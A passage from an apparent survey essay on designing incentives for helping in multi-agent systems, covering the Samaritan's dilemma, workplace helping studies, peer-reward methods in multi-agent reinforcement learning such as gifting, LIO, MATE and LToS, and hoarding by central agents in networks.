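An agent may also call for help it doesn't need. Suppose it already has enough, and another unit would be worth only 0.5 to it. If calling doesn't reduce its reward, it calls. A neighbour sends the unit, loses 2 and collects a bonus of 3. Both agents' rewards go up, while group welfare falls by 1.5.

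Checking the caller's need before awarding the bonus prevents this. People who pool risks often rely on two rules: ask only when in need, and give if able. *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* describes three experiments on whether people follow these rules more when resources are visible, and reports more cheating when they are hidden. In a simulation, the program can read each agent's stock. Where agents belong to different owners, the designer may have to rely on the agents' own reports, which again gives them a reason to exaggerate their need.

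But a check on need cannot stop an agent from neglecting its own reserve, because the resulting shortfall is real. In the earlier example of the Samaritan's dilemma, the agent in need could have secured its own unit in advance by giving up 1 point, leaving it with a score of 5. Better coordination among the neighbours can make this problem worse. In the race with the best bonus, help arrives 81 per cent of the time, so relying on it gives an expected score of 4.85. This is less than 5, so the agent prepares. When the neighbours take turns, help is certain and relying on it gives a score of 6, so the agent stops preparing and the group's gain drops from 5 to 4.

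Buchanan described the dilemma in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay that *The Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* sets out the payoffs in Buchanan's "active" version, where the giver has already shown a wish to help. They range from 4 for the most preferred outcome to 1 for the least, with the giver's payoff listed first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
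|---|---|---|
| Giver helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Giver refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The giver prefers to help in both columns. Knowing this, the recipient works less. The giver still helps, but ends up with 3 instead of 4.

A giver could break the pattern by refusing to help until the recipient starts working. According to an essay on the economics site ProMarket, Buchanan thought this required "strategic courage", a willingness to accept pain now for a better arrangement later, and he feared that people had become too soft for it. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism explicitly to Buchanan's model and concludes that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage. Similarly, in the 6-and-2 example, once the agent in need has failed to prepare, a lone potential helper that refuses to help gives up 6w − 2 in reward, which is 1 at w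 = 0.5 and 4 at w = 1. A helping bonus also increases the reward it gives up by refusing.

Ordinary training is unlikely to teach a neighbour to refuse help so that the recipient learns to prepare. At w = 1, a refusal immediately reduces the neighbour's reward by 4. It adds 1 in each later round, but only once the recipient has learned to prepare, which may take thousands of episodes. A standard learning algorithm credits an action only with rewards that follow in the same episode, so it counts the loss from refusing but not the later gain.

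The designer can take over this job. Sescon describes the most common proposals for human givers, which are to announce the conditions for help in advance and to let someone else make the decision, with instructions to enforce those conditions. For learning agents, one such condition is a penalty for requesting help, which the program deducts from the recipient's reward whenever help arrives.

Suppose the price is 2, the same as the helper's loss. Relying on certain help is now worth 4 to the agent in need, and preparing is still worth 5, so it prepares. If preparing cost 3 instead of 1, preparing would be worth only 3 and the agent would call for help, which is better for the group because the neighbour loses only 2 by supplying the unit. The same price discourages the needless call, since the caller would pay 2 to gain 0.5. A much higher price would deter useful requests. At a price of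 5, an agent would not ask for a unit worth 4 to it, even though the transfer would raise group welfare by 2.

Sutter, in *Good Samaritans and health insurance*, gives charges for ambulance rides and wilderness rescues as real examples of such a price. These charges limit abuse, but some people who need help cannot pay them. A deduction from a training reward avoids this problem because an agent cannot run out of reward. But if agents must use credits from a limited budget to call for help, an agent that has had several emergencies may be unable to call during the next one.

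Some help does not weaken the recipient's effort at all. Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help substitutes for what recipients do for themselves, and illustrates this with a farm household that works four hours a day but still falls short of food:

- Food that just covers the shortfall leaves the working day at four hours.
- More food than that cuts it to two.
- A tractor and training raise it to eight, if the household has enough land to use them.
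- A tractor without extra land may reduce it, because the household can rent the tractor out.

In Philippine household data, Sescon found that gifts and remittances generally substituted for work, although among high-effort workers they were associated with longer hours. Similarly, a lookout tower that receives spare crews may keep fewer of its own. One that receives better sensors may have more reason to prepare, because it can place its crews more effectively.

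### When a small incentive buys no help

An employer who makes real payments must also decide whether to induce help at all. Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, modelled an employer whose workers divide their effort between their own tasks and helping others. Effort makes a good result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The employer can design pay so that each worker specialises, or so that workers help one another. Itoh gives a sufficient condition for teamwork to be the better choice, based on how teamwork affects incentives. Itoh also proves that the employer wants either a clear division of labour or a substantial amount of teamwork.

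A simpler example shows why a small incentive can be worse than none. Suppose an hour of help adds 6 to a colleague's result but leaves the worker who helps 2 worse off. The worker will help only if the employer pays them more than a third of the colleague's result. A share of 10 per cent brings no help, yet it makes the worker's pay depend on the colleague's luck. A worker who dislikes risk will want compensation for that, so the employer pays more without getting any help.

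The conclusion changes if the worker loses almost nothing by helping for the first few minutes, perhaps because they have idle time. Suppose the worker loses h² by helping for h hours. With a share g of the colleague's result, the worker's net gain is 6gh − h², which is highest at h = 3g. Even with a share of 10 per cent, the worker then helps for 18 minutes.

Learning agents don't need extra reward for taking risks unless the designer builds in that preference, but a bonus must still reach a threshold before they help. In the 6-and-2 example, bonuses of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 all fail to produce any help, and a designer who tried only those values might wrongly conclude that bonuses don't work. A small bonus is enough only when the reward for helping is already close to the reward for not helping, as it was for many of the lookout towers.

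### When colleagues compete for promotion

Other workplace incentives can discourage helping. In *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, Drago and Garvey (1998) found that Australian workers with stronger promotion incentives helped their coworkers less and put more effort into their own work. Piece rates, which pay for individual output, and profit-sharing seemed to have little effect on helping.

Drago and Garvey's 1993 working paper of the same title describes the data in detail. In 1988, 839 employees at 23 workplaces returned usable questionnaires, a response rate of 40.6 per cent. The main analysis covers 723 of them in 82 workgroups. Employees reported how often their colleagues refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery, so they did not have to judge their own helpfulness. Fifty-six per cent answered "never".

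Drago and Garvey had no direct measure of the prize workers could win through promotion, so they estimated it from how much more members of a group earned than their schooling, experience, occupation and similar characteristics would predict. For workgroups with longer average service, they then calculated the effect of raising this prize from about $30 to $63 a week per member. The predicted chance that a worker would say colleagues never refused fell from 51.5 to 41.6 per cent. When they allowed for the prize's interactions with job variety and team meetings, it fell only to 47.3 per cent.

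Large prizes seem to discourage helping by making people compete, rather than by demoralising them with unequal pay. Absenteeism was lower where the estimated prizes were larger, which suggests that people were working harder for themselves. Measures of overall pay inequality did not predict helping.

The evidence is fairly limited. It does not test a bonus for helping itself, and lending tools is a narrow form of help. Employers that depend heavily on teamwork may also choose small promotion prizes for that reason. In the full sample, the link between prizes and helping held after controlling for differences between workplaces. In the long-service groups behind the percentages above, it was no longer statistically significant when Drago and Garvey added controls for each company. The working paper also reported that piece rates increased helping in those groups, but the published version's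 summary does not repeat this result.

In their model, a worker who helps a rival for promotion improves the rival's rating, and such a bonus has to make up for this. Setting aside the time it takes, helping raises the worker's own chance of promotion only if supervisors credit the helper with more than half of the help. In the survey, large prizes did less damage in groups that met frequently with their supervisors, perhaps because the supervisors could better see who had helped.

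Learning agents face a similar contest if their reward depends on outperforming one another, or if the designer repeatedly copies the highest scorers and discards the rest. In the 6-and-2 example, sending a unit lowers the sender's outcome by 2 and raises the recipient's by 6, so the sender's lead over the recipient shrinks by 8. If the sender's reward is that lead, a bonus of 3 is too small to make helping worthwhile, and the bonus would have to exceed 8.

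## Letting agents reward each other

The bonus for helping can also come from the agents themselves. In the 6-and-2 example, the agent in need could give its neighbour any amount of reward between 2 and 6 in exchange for a unit, and both would be better off. If it gives 3, the neighbour gains 1 and the agent in need gains 3. The group still gains 4, because the transfer only moves reward from one agent to another.

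When the recipient gives the sender some of its own reward, the designer doesn't need to know what a unit is worth or how much sending it reduces the sender's reward. The agent in need gives up reward for only one unit, because a second would be useless to it. Like the penalty for requesting help, giving up reward also discourages needless requests.

Selfish agents have an incentive to break the bargain. If the agent in need is supposed to give the reward of 3 after the unit arrives, it does better to keep the reward. If it gives the reward first, the neighbour does better to take it and keep the unit. In a one-off exchange, each agent expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade. They need either repeated exchanges, in which an agent that cheats loses future trades, or a commitment that neither can break.

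### The second-order free-rider problem

Rewarding help is harder when several agents benefit from it. Suppose a neighbour's help is worth 2 to each of three agents, instead of 6 to one. The helper still loses 2, so it needs a slightly larger reward, say 2.1. If the three beneficiaries give 0.7 each, each of them gains 1.3. But if one gives nothing and the other two make up the difference, that agent gains 2 and the others gain 0.95 each. An agent that expects to give all 2.1 itself would lose 0.1, so it gives nothing. All three may then wait for each other to give the reward, and the neighbour doesn't help.

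Rewarding helpers is itself a contribution to the group, and each agent would rather leave it to the others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. Letting agents reward each other can therefore shift Olson's problem from the agents who could help to the agents who could reward them.

### Gifts that agents stopped giving

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simple form of payment in Harvest, the game in which apples grow back only if enough are left nearby. Ten agents could each choose an action that sent a gift worth 1, split equally among all the agents within range. They could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 of its 1,000 time steps. The size of a gift was fixed, so the agents had to learn only when to give. The experiment compared three rules for who bears the cost:

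- **Zero-sum:** the giver loses 1 for every gift.
- **Fixed budget:** each agent can give away 40 per episode and loses no reward by doing so.
- **Replenishable budget:** each agent earns 1 of gift budget for every two apples it collects, and again loses no reward by giving.

Agents that could not give gifts went through a long collapse between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training, when they picked apples faster than the apples could grow back. They recovered by learning to shoot each other often enough to limit the number of active pickers. Agents with either kind of budget went through the same collapse. The zero-sum agents almost entirely avoided it and reached their best results around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others. In the end, all four groups did about equally well.

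The zero-sum rule seems to have worked partly by accident. Early in training, the learning algorithm makes agents try random actions, including gifts, and every gift to agents within range reduced the giver's reward by 1. Lupu and Precup believe that the agents learned to shoot whoever was in front of them to avoid these losses. By the time apples ran short, they could already shoot accurately. During the period when the agents without gifts collapsed, the zero-sum agents fired only about a quarter as often as those agents did but removed more agents from the game.

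Lupu and Precup also think that gifts encouraged restraint. Tests with both gifts and shooting disabled showed that the zero-sum agents had become greedy more slowly than the rest. But an agent could not tell the others apart, and its gift went to everyone in range, so it had no good way to reward a particular agent for leaving apples to regrow.

Giving eventually dropped to almost nothing under all three rules. Lupu and Precup explain that each agent did best by receiving the others' gifts while continuing to collect apples. This is second-order free riding. It happened even when giving did not reduce the giver's reward, presumably because an agent can't pick apples during a time step it uses to give.

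### Learning what a reward will change

Agents may also stop giving because they never find out that it works. A gift usually changes the recipient's behaviour only in later episodes, too late for ordinary reinforcement learning to credit the gift. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed a method called LIO to deal with this delay. It repeats four steps:

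1. The agents play an episode and pay each other incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy using its own rewards and the incentives it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer works out how its incentives changed the others' policies, and how those changes affected its own outcome in the new episode. It then adjusts its incentives to improve that outcome.

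Each agent has a separate neural network that sets the incentives it gives the others. The network uses the agent's observations and the other agents' actions to give each of them an incentive between 0 and a maximum of 2 or 3, depending on the game. LIO can include a penalty for these incentives when it trains the network, but it never subtracts them from the reward that the giver's own policy learns from. In the experiments, the weight on this penalty was 1 in one game, 0.0001 in another and 0 in a third. Yang and colleagues found that too high a weight drove the incentives to zero before the agents could learn the incentives' effects, and warn that a weight of zero may lead to wasteful incentives.

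The first test was Escape Room, in the version where one agent takes a penalty of 1 for pulling a lever so that another can leave and earn 10. LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9. With three agents, two of which had to pull the lever, they came close to the best possible total of 8. Ordinary learners finished below zero. Giving ordinary learners an extra action for rewarding each other sometimes worked, but results varied widely between runs.

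In Cleanup, one of two LIO agents cleaned the river while the other ate almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their combined reward approached that of agents trained centrally to maximise the group's reward. For much of training, the eater rewarded successful cleaning more than attempts that missed the waste. Late in training, it began rewarding misses too, which shows that learned incentives, like a designer's bonus, can come to reward the act rather than the result. Yang and colleagues suggest that the cleaner by then rarely missed, so the eater had "forgotten" the difference.

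Most of these tests avoid the second-order free-rider problem because only one agent benefits from the help. One agent leaves the room in the two- and three-agent games, and one eats in Cleanup. Yang and colleagues report that LIO also worked in a five-agent Escape Room where three agents pull the lever and two leave, but two is still very few agents that might give rewards.

Payments in LIO can also persuade an agent to accept a bad deal. In LIO's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it scores −3 and the other scores 0. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate. But when Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the ordinary learner cooperated and the LIO agent defected.

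The pair's total rose from the −4 of mutual defection to about −3, but the cooperator bore nearly all of that loss, so its real outcome was worse than if both had defected. An incentive just over 1 can cause this, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does. If the incentive were money from the other player, the cooperator would end up at about −2 and the other player at about −1. Because the incentive is only a training signal, it changes the cooperator's behaviour without compensating it.

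### Tokens that cost nothing to send

In both gifting and LIO, the recipient has no way to respond to a payment. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a method that adds a reply. They first proposed it in 2022 and call it MATE, for mutual acknowledgment token exchange. At each time step:

1. Each agent compares its latest reward with its average so far in the episode. If it is doing at least as well as before, it thanks all its neighbours by sending each a token.
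2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own latest reward and makes the same comparison. If it is doing at least as well as before, it replies with a positive token. If not, it replies with a negative one.

A second version compares predicted future rewards instead, which helps when rewards are rare. The designer sets the size of the token, so the agents do not learn how much to send. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) gives a formula that adds the tokens an agent receives to its reward and subtracts nothing for the tokens it sends.

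Suppose the agent in need in the 6-and-2 example sends tokens only when it gets a unit, and ignore any tokens the neighbours send each other. If the token is 1, a neighbour that sends its unit ends up with −1, so it replies with a negative token and learns to keep its stock. If the token is 3, that neighbour ends up with +1, but the two neighbours that kept their units receive the same token and end up with +3. MATE's tokens are therefore not a selective incentive. They recreate the volunteer's dilemma, in which a neighbour gains by helping if nobody else will, but gains more if another neighbour helps.

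Phan and colleagues report that MATE reached and maintained much more cooperation than earlier methods of peer reward in three social dilemmas. Those tests used tokens of 1. Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *MEDIATE*, then tried values from 0 to 8 in a game where agents cooperate by collecting coins of their own colour and leaving the rest. A value of 1 worked well with two, four and six agents but failed when the game's rewards were made smaller. With more agents, 1.5 worked better and the range of useful values narrowed. Tokens that were too large failed as well as tokens that were too small. (In the ventilator study, by contrast, the size of the thank-you tokens made little difference.)

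Two agents also cooperated more when their tokens had the same value (both 1 or both 2) than when one used 1 and the other 2. Altmann and colleagues conclude that agents shouldn't choose their values independently. In their method, each agent starts with a token of 0.1 and adjusts it as its estimate of its future rewards changes. The agents then agree on a common value, using a cryptographic technique that keeps each agent's figure private. Altmann and colleagues report that this method produced more cooperation than fixed tokens.

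*Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) also replaces the fixed token with one that adapts during training. Agents tell each other whether their situations are improving, and penalise themselves when rewards are unequal. This version learned faster than MATE and beat it on several other measures. The test had only four agents, though, and choosing a token seems harder in larger groups.

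### Sharing rewards with neighbours

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents LToS, short for "learning to share". Each agent divides its reward between itself and its neighbours in shares that add up to 100 per cent, so it loses whatever it gives away. Each agent has two policies. One chooses the shares at every time step and learns from the whole group's reward. The other chooses the agent's ordinary actions and learns from the reward the agent has after sharing.

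The simplest test puts two agents in a corridor with a goal at each end and one in the middle. Reaching any goal earns a reward of 1. The middle one is closer, but if both agents go for it, only one is rewarded. Ordinary learners both went for the middle and averaged about 0.5. LToS agents learned to go to opposite ends and averaged close to 1. One of them began by giving its whole reward to the other. It then had nothing to gain from racing to the middle, and its partner did best if both reached a goal.

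Yi and colleagues also tested larger groups. In a game called Jungle, 20 agents search for 12 items of food. Eating earns a reward of 1, and attacking another agent earns 2 but reduces the victim's reward by 4. In two traffic simulations, each agent controls the lights at one junction. One simulation uses a grid of 36 junctions, and the other uses 33 junctions and real traffic data from Shenzhen. The traffic columns give the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for at each junction.

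| Method | Jungle: average reward | Grid: red lights | Shenzhen: red lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| No sharing | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |

Most of the benefit came from adjusting the shares as conditions changed. On the grid, fixed shares did slightly worse than no sharing, and in Jungle they did worse once there were 40 or more agents. With LToS, most junctions kept less of their own reward during the two busiest periods, when a queue at one junction is most likely to affect the next.

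LIO worked in small games but did poorly in these tests. In Jungle, its agents earned nothing on average, and on the grid, vehicles waited at about ten times as many red lights as with no sharing. Yi and colleagues point out that each LIO agent has to predict how all the others will learn, which is difficult with 20 agents that move around and can't be told apart. They also suspect that LIO's sensitivity to its settings hurt its results in traffic. Researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so better settings might have narrowed the gap.

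LToS avoids the second-order free-rider problem by training the sharing policy to benefit the group, so no agent decides for selfish reasons whether to share its reward. The method is therefore closer to learning the weight w separately for each pair of neighbours than to a market. It suits traffic lights run by one city, but companies that each own some of the agents would have little reason to use it.

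### The sharer's dilemma

*The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents* (Belzner, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that decide selfishly how much to share. In its introductory example, a yellow agent and a blue agent can pick up a blue coin, which is worth 2 to the blue agent and 1 to the yellow agent. If both try, each has an even chance of getting it, so the blue agent expects 1 and the yellow agent expects 0.5. If the yellow agent leaves the coin, the blue agent is sure to get 2 and can give 1 to the yellow agent. Each then has 1, and their expected total rises from 1.5 to 2.

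Belzner and colleagues call this a strong improvement for the pair, but the blue agent has 1 with or without the deal, so it has no reason to agree. A payment of 0.75 would work better, leaving the yellow agent with 0.75 and the blue agent with 1.25. Both gain from any payment between 0.5 and 1.

But once the blue agent has the coin, it does best to keep the full reward of 2. If the yellow agent left the coin hoping for a share, it gets 0 instead of the 0.5 it could have expected by competing. An agent that relies on voluntary sharing can therefore end up worse off than if nobody had suggested sharing.

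Belzner and colleagues simulated markets in which overproduction hurts everyone. Groups of 10, 50 or 100 agents each chose how much to produce and how much reward to give away, and each gift was divided equally among the other agents. Some agents in each group could not share. The more agents that could share, the higher the group's total, but the agents that shared earned less than those that did not. In this sharer's dilemma, every agent benefits from being among sharers but would do better still by not sharing.

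This result follows from the payment rule, because an agent that gives away 1 less keeps 1 more and still receives its share of everyone else's gifts. It is more puzzling that selfish agents shared at all. The search method may partly explain this, because it always keeps some random variation in each agent's choices. Since a gift cannot be negative, that variation keeps the average gift above zero even if the best choice is to give nothing.

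### How much players must commit to give away

In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) have each player make a binding commitment before the game to give the others a fixed proportion of whatever it earns. Willis and colleagues calculate the smallest proportion that makes cooperating each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates gives the other player 3, and a player who defects earns 1. The table shows one player's reward before the agreement and, after the arrow, its reward if both agree to give away 30 per cent of their rewards.

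| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 → 3 | 0 → 1.2 |
| Defect | 4 → 2.8 | 1 → 1 |

In both columns, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating before the agreement, and cooperating earns 0.2 more than defecting after it. When both players cooperate, the payments cancel and each still earns 3.

To find the threshold, let s be the proportion that a player keeps. By defecting, it earns 1 and keeps s of it, but its partner earns 3 less, and the player would have received 1 − s of that. Cooperating is therefore better when

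3(1 − s) > s,

or when s is below 3/4. Each player has to give away more than a quarter of its reward.

The 6-and-2 example has the same ratio of benefit to cost, so two agents that might each need the other's help would also each have to give away more than a quarter of their outcome. This matches the earlier result for w, because an agent that keeps 3/4 of its own outcome and receives 1/4 of its partner's weights its partner's outcome 1/3 as much as its own.

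In larger groups, the share of rewards that players can keep depends on who helps whom. If each player's cooperation benefits everyone equally, the limit for n players is s = 3/(n + 2), so four players can keep at most half of their rewards and 100 players only about 3 per cent. But if the players form a ring in which each helps one other and shares rewards only with the player that helps it, everyone can keep up to 3/4, however large the ring is. In a network of agents that affect only their neighbours, sharing rewards with the whole group would therefore be wasteful.

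Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma excludes games in which extra cooperation can be harmful. The 6-and-2 example with three neighbours is such a game, because a second unit is useless. In a similar three-player game of theirs, the group does best when exactly two cooperate. If each player keeps 60 per cent of its reward and shares the rest equally, each of the three possible pairs is an equilibrium, but the players have no way of knowing which pair should cooperate. They can name the pair in advance and choose payments that make following the plan each player's best choice whatever the others do, but then each player can keep only 27 per cent. A simple rota that everyone can see would let them keep far more.

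### Voluntary or binding, created or taken

The agreement has to be binding because each player would rather not pay once the game is over, which is also why the blue agent keeps its coin. Willis and colleagues suggest enforcing payment through legal contracts or code that pays automatically, or letting the agents inspect each other's programs beforehand. Payments also need a currency that everyone values equally.

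Even with perfect enforcement, a player may refuse to sign. In the game of Chicken, a player that expects its partner to give way can earn 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement. The calculation is also slow for large groups. In one of Willis and colleagues' test games, it took 86 seconds with 17 players, and the time roughly tripled with each added player.

Tokens created from nothing require no contract, because sending them doesn't reduce the sender's own reward. This weakens the second-order free-rider problem, but it also removes the reason to reward only real help. Two agents could increase their rewards by sending each other tokens at every time step, like the neighbours that passed one unit back and forth for bonuses. If each token were deducted from the sender's own reward, the same exchange would gain them nothing, and all rewards would still sum to group welfare.

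Willis and colleagues object that methods that add rewards often leave the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that independent, self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt them. The objection matters less when one designer trains all the agents, because the designer can create rewards freely, like Holmström's outside payer. It matters more if the agents keep learning after they are put to work for different owners. If the tokens stop then, helping again lowers the helper's own reward by 2 and brings it nothing in return, so the agents can unlearn it.

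## Keeping central agents from hoarding

Rewards for helping, whether from the designer or from other agents, can cause resources to pile up at a central agent, one that many others can send resources to. In Siedler's simulation, the middle lookout tower is central because of how each tower's neighbours are picked.

### Why the centre of the grid fills up

Place nine agents in three rows of three, one unit of distance apart, and let each send resources to its three nearest neighbours.

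- A corner agent has two side agents at distance 1 and the centre at distance 1.41. Everyone else is further away, so these three are its neighbours.
- An agent in the middle of a side has two corners and the centre at distance 1.
- The centre has all four side agents at distance 1, but room for only three of them on its list.

The centre is therefore on all eight other agents' lists, so it can receive from all of them, but it can send to only three. A corner is on only two lists. Three of the side agents are on three lists, and the fourth, which the centre leaves out, is on two.

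Suppose every agent starts with one unit and earns a bonus for each unit it sends, whatever the recipient already holds. All neighbours are then equally good choices, so an agent may as well pick one at random. If the outer agents send everything they have in every round, a third of it goes to the centre. A centre that keeps what it receives has, on average, 3.7 of the nine units after one round and 7.9 after five rounds.

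A selfish central agent will keep its resource units unless it is rewarded for sending them. If s units are worth √s to the agent that holds them, each extra unit adds less than the one before. A central agent with nine units would then lose only 0.17 by sending one, but it would get nothing back.

If the centre can earn the bonus too, it will send units to get it, but its neighbours send a third of them straight back. When all nine agents keep sending everything at random, the centre holds 2.25 units on average and the others about 0.84 each. The imbalance is worse if an agent can send only one unit per time step, because while the others still have stock, the centre receives 2.7 units per step and can send only one.

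### When a large stock is not hoarding

Nine units are worth 3 to the group if the central agent holds them all, and 9 if nine agents hold one each. A cap of two units per agent prevents most of this loss. If the central agent holds two units and seven others hold one each, the total is 1.4 + 7 = 8.4. But the cap also allows four agents to hold two units each and a fifth to hold one, for a total of 6.7.

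But when only the centre faces a fire, units are worth nothing anywhere else. Nine units at the centre are still worth 3, and the cap cuts this to 1.4. The size of an agent's stock is therefore a poor sign of hoarding. A better test is whether its last unit would be worth more elsewhere. By this test, the centre is hoarding when all nine agents face a fire, because its ninth unit adds 0.17 and would add 1 at an agent with nothing. It is not hoarding when only the centre faces a fire, because the ninth unit still adds 0.17 there and would add nothing elsewhere.

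The value of a unit should include the chance that its holder will later send it to someone who needs it. Suppose a fire is equally likely to threaten any one of the nine agents, and each agent can make one transfer once it knows which. A centre with all nine units can use them itself or send them to one of three neighbours, so they are worth 1.33 on average. If each agent instead holds one unit and sends it whenever the threatened agent is one it can send to, the average is 1.96. A centre that could send to all eight others would do better still, because its stock would be worth 3 wherever the fire broke out. Units are therefore better stored with an agent that can send to many others, but the centre of this grid can send to only three, even though many agents can send to it.

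### Comparing the remedies

The table gives the total value to the group under several rules. The total for the cap holds when the centre is full. The totals for the last three rules hold when every agent starts with one unit and responds as the rule intends.

| Rule | All nine face a fire | Only the centre does |
|---|---|---|
| None, and everything ends up at the centre | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed cap of two | 8.4 | 1.4 |
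| Cap tied to everyone's needs | 9 | 3 |
| Credit that falls as the recipient's stock rises | 9 | 3 |
| Charge of 0.5 for each unit held | 9 | 1 |

**A fixed cap** is the easiest rule to run because it only requires checking how much the recipient holds. Siedler's untested proposal to limit the support one tower can receive is an example. A cap reduces the total value only slightly when needs differ moderately. If resources are worth twice as much at the centre as elsewhere and agents can divide them freely, the best split gives the centre 3 and the others 0.75 each, for a total of 10.4. A cap of two lowers that to 10.3. The loss becomes serious when one agent needs nearly everything. The cap also has to rise with the total supply. With 18 units in the grid, a cap of two would leave every agent at its limit and block all transfers.

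A **cap tied to need** works well when need is a definite number, such as the number of patients who require a ventilator. A bonus limited to the recipient's shortfall applies the same idea through rewards. The cap is harder to set when extra units keep adding a little value, as they do here. The centre faces the same fire in both columns of the table, yet it should hold one unit in one case and nine in the other. A cap based on the centre's own need cannot get both cases right, so the program has to know what every agent needs. If the agents report their own needs, they can raise their caps by exaggerating.

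Under **falling credit**, the sender earns whatever its unit adds at the recipient, which is 1 for the first unit, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third. An agent with one unit keeps it rather than send it to an agent that already has one, because it would lose 1 and earn only 0.41. A centre with nine units loses 0.17 by sending one to an empty neighbour and earns 1, so it sends the unit. When only the centre faces a fire, the others lose nothing by sending and earn credit for it. This rule is the most attractive in the table because the program needs information about only two agents at a time.

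This reward can still fail in the same two ways as a shortfall bonus. First, it can give senders too much credit, unless the program credits units that arrive together in order, so that the eighth earns only 0.18, and takes the credit back if the recipient sends the unit away again. Second, transfers can stall. Suppose the centre has two units, one corner has none and everyone else has one. Moving a unit from the centre to the corner would add 0.59 to the total, but the unit would have to go through a side agent. The centre would lose 0.41 and earn 0.41 by sending it to the side agent, so the reward gives it no reason to start, though random exploration may still get the unit moving.

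**A charge for holding units** can discourage hoarding. If the charge is 0.5 per unit, an agent that faces a fire gains by keeping its first unit, worth 1, but not its second, worth 0.41. The program needs only the agent's own stock as input, but the designer has to set the right charge. If only the centre faces a fire, the same charge makes it give up eight units that nobody else can use. The correct charge is what the unit would be worth elsewhere, which is zero in that case, and the designer again needs information about every agent to find it. A charge also gives an agent no reason to choose a good recipient, because sending the unit to anyone ends the charge.

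A designer can also change who sends to whom, which requires only a map. If agents can send only to those directly beside, above or below them, corners have two neighbours, side agents three and the centre four, and each agent can receive only from those same neighbours. Under random sending, the centre's average stock falls from 2.25 units to 1.5. The drawback is that fewer agents can help the centre when it is in trouble. If each agent has one unit, only four can reach the centre in a single move, so it has five units, worth 2.2, instead of nine, worth 3. If the centre can instead send to all eight others, its average stock under random sending stays at 2.25, but it becomes a useful depot.

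### A centre that contributes nothing

A fire warning can reach every neighbour at once, whereas a fire crew can be in only one place. Economists call help like the warning a public good. A central agent cannot hoard warnings at other agents' expense, but it can rely on theirs without ever sending its own.

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, found that every network has an equilibrium in which some people contribute and others free ride. In many networks, every equilibrium is like this. It can even be good for the group, if the contributors between them have links to many others. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, extend the model to one-way links. In both versions, a player's payoff is

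b(own contribution + contributions that reach the player) − c × own contribution,

where c is the cost per unit and each extra unit adds less benefit b than the last. A player therefore tops up what it receives to some target amount and contributes nothing if it already receives that much. With b(x) = 2√x and c = 1, the target is 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that when agents keep adjusting to one another, an equilibrium can be stable only if each agent contributes either the full target or nothing. In the three-by-three grid, the centre never contributes in such an equilibrium. It receives from all eight other agents, so it would contribute only if none of them did. But its contribution reaches only three of them, so the other five would still have to contribute.

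Instead, only three or four of the outer agents contribute. If the four corners contribute 1 each, each corner's payoff is 2 − 1 = 1 and the centre's is 4. According to Huang and colleagues' theorem on two-way links, letting the centre reach all eight outer agents would preserve these equilibria. It would also add one where only the centre contributes, so the extra links would make it possible for the centre to contribute but wouldn't guarantee it.

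Adding links can also make things worse. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that a link gives people access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to provide it, so a network with some links missing can be better overall. *Netflix Games* (Gerke, Gutin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two friends, Isabella and John, each invite three other friends to a restaurant. Each guest knows only the person who invited them. Everyone has a car but would rather get a lift.

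With three passenger seats per car, Isabella and John can each drive their own three friends, so two cars are enough. With four seats, each would also offer the other a lift. One of them would then stop driving, and that person's three friends would have to drive themselves. At least four people drive in every equilibrium with four seats. The smaller cars make it possible for only two people to drive because Isabella and John have no seat left to offer each other.

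A limit on sharing can also have the opposite effect. In another of Gerke and colleagues' examples, one person has four friends who do not know each other, and all five want access to a streaming service. If an account holder can share with all their friends, there are two equilibria: either the central person buys an account or the other four do. If each holder can share with at most three friends, only the second is still an equilibrium. If the central person bought an account, one friend would be left out and would buy their own. The central person could then use that friend's account and would have no reason to keep paying. This limit is on how many people an agent can help, not on how much it can receive, and a designer who confuses the two could turn the central agent into a free rider.

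### What an efficient bargain would ask of the centre

If the agents could negotiate, the central ones would contribute a great deal. Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, represent each agent's benefit from another's effort as a link in a network. In a summary of the paper, Elliott and Golub (2021) define the strength of a link as how much of its own effort one agent would give for a unit of the other's. They calculate the network's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly benefits multiply as agents pass them around. If nobody is making an effort and the eigenvalue is above 1, some deal would benefit everyone. At an efficient outcome where everyone contributes, the eigenvalue is exactly 1.

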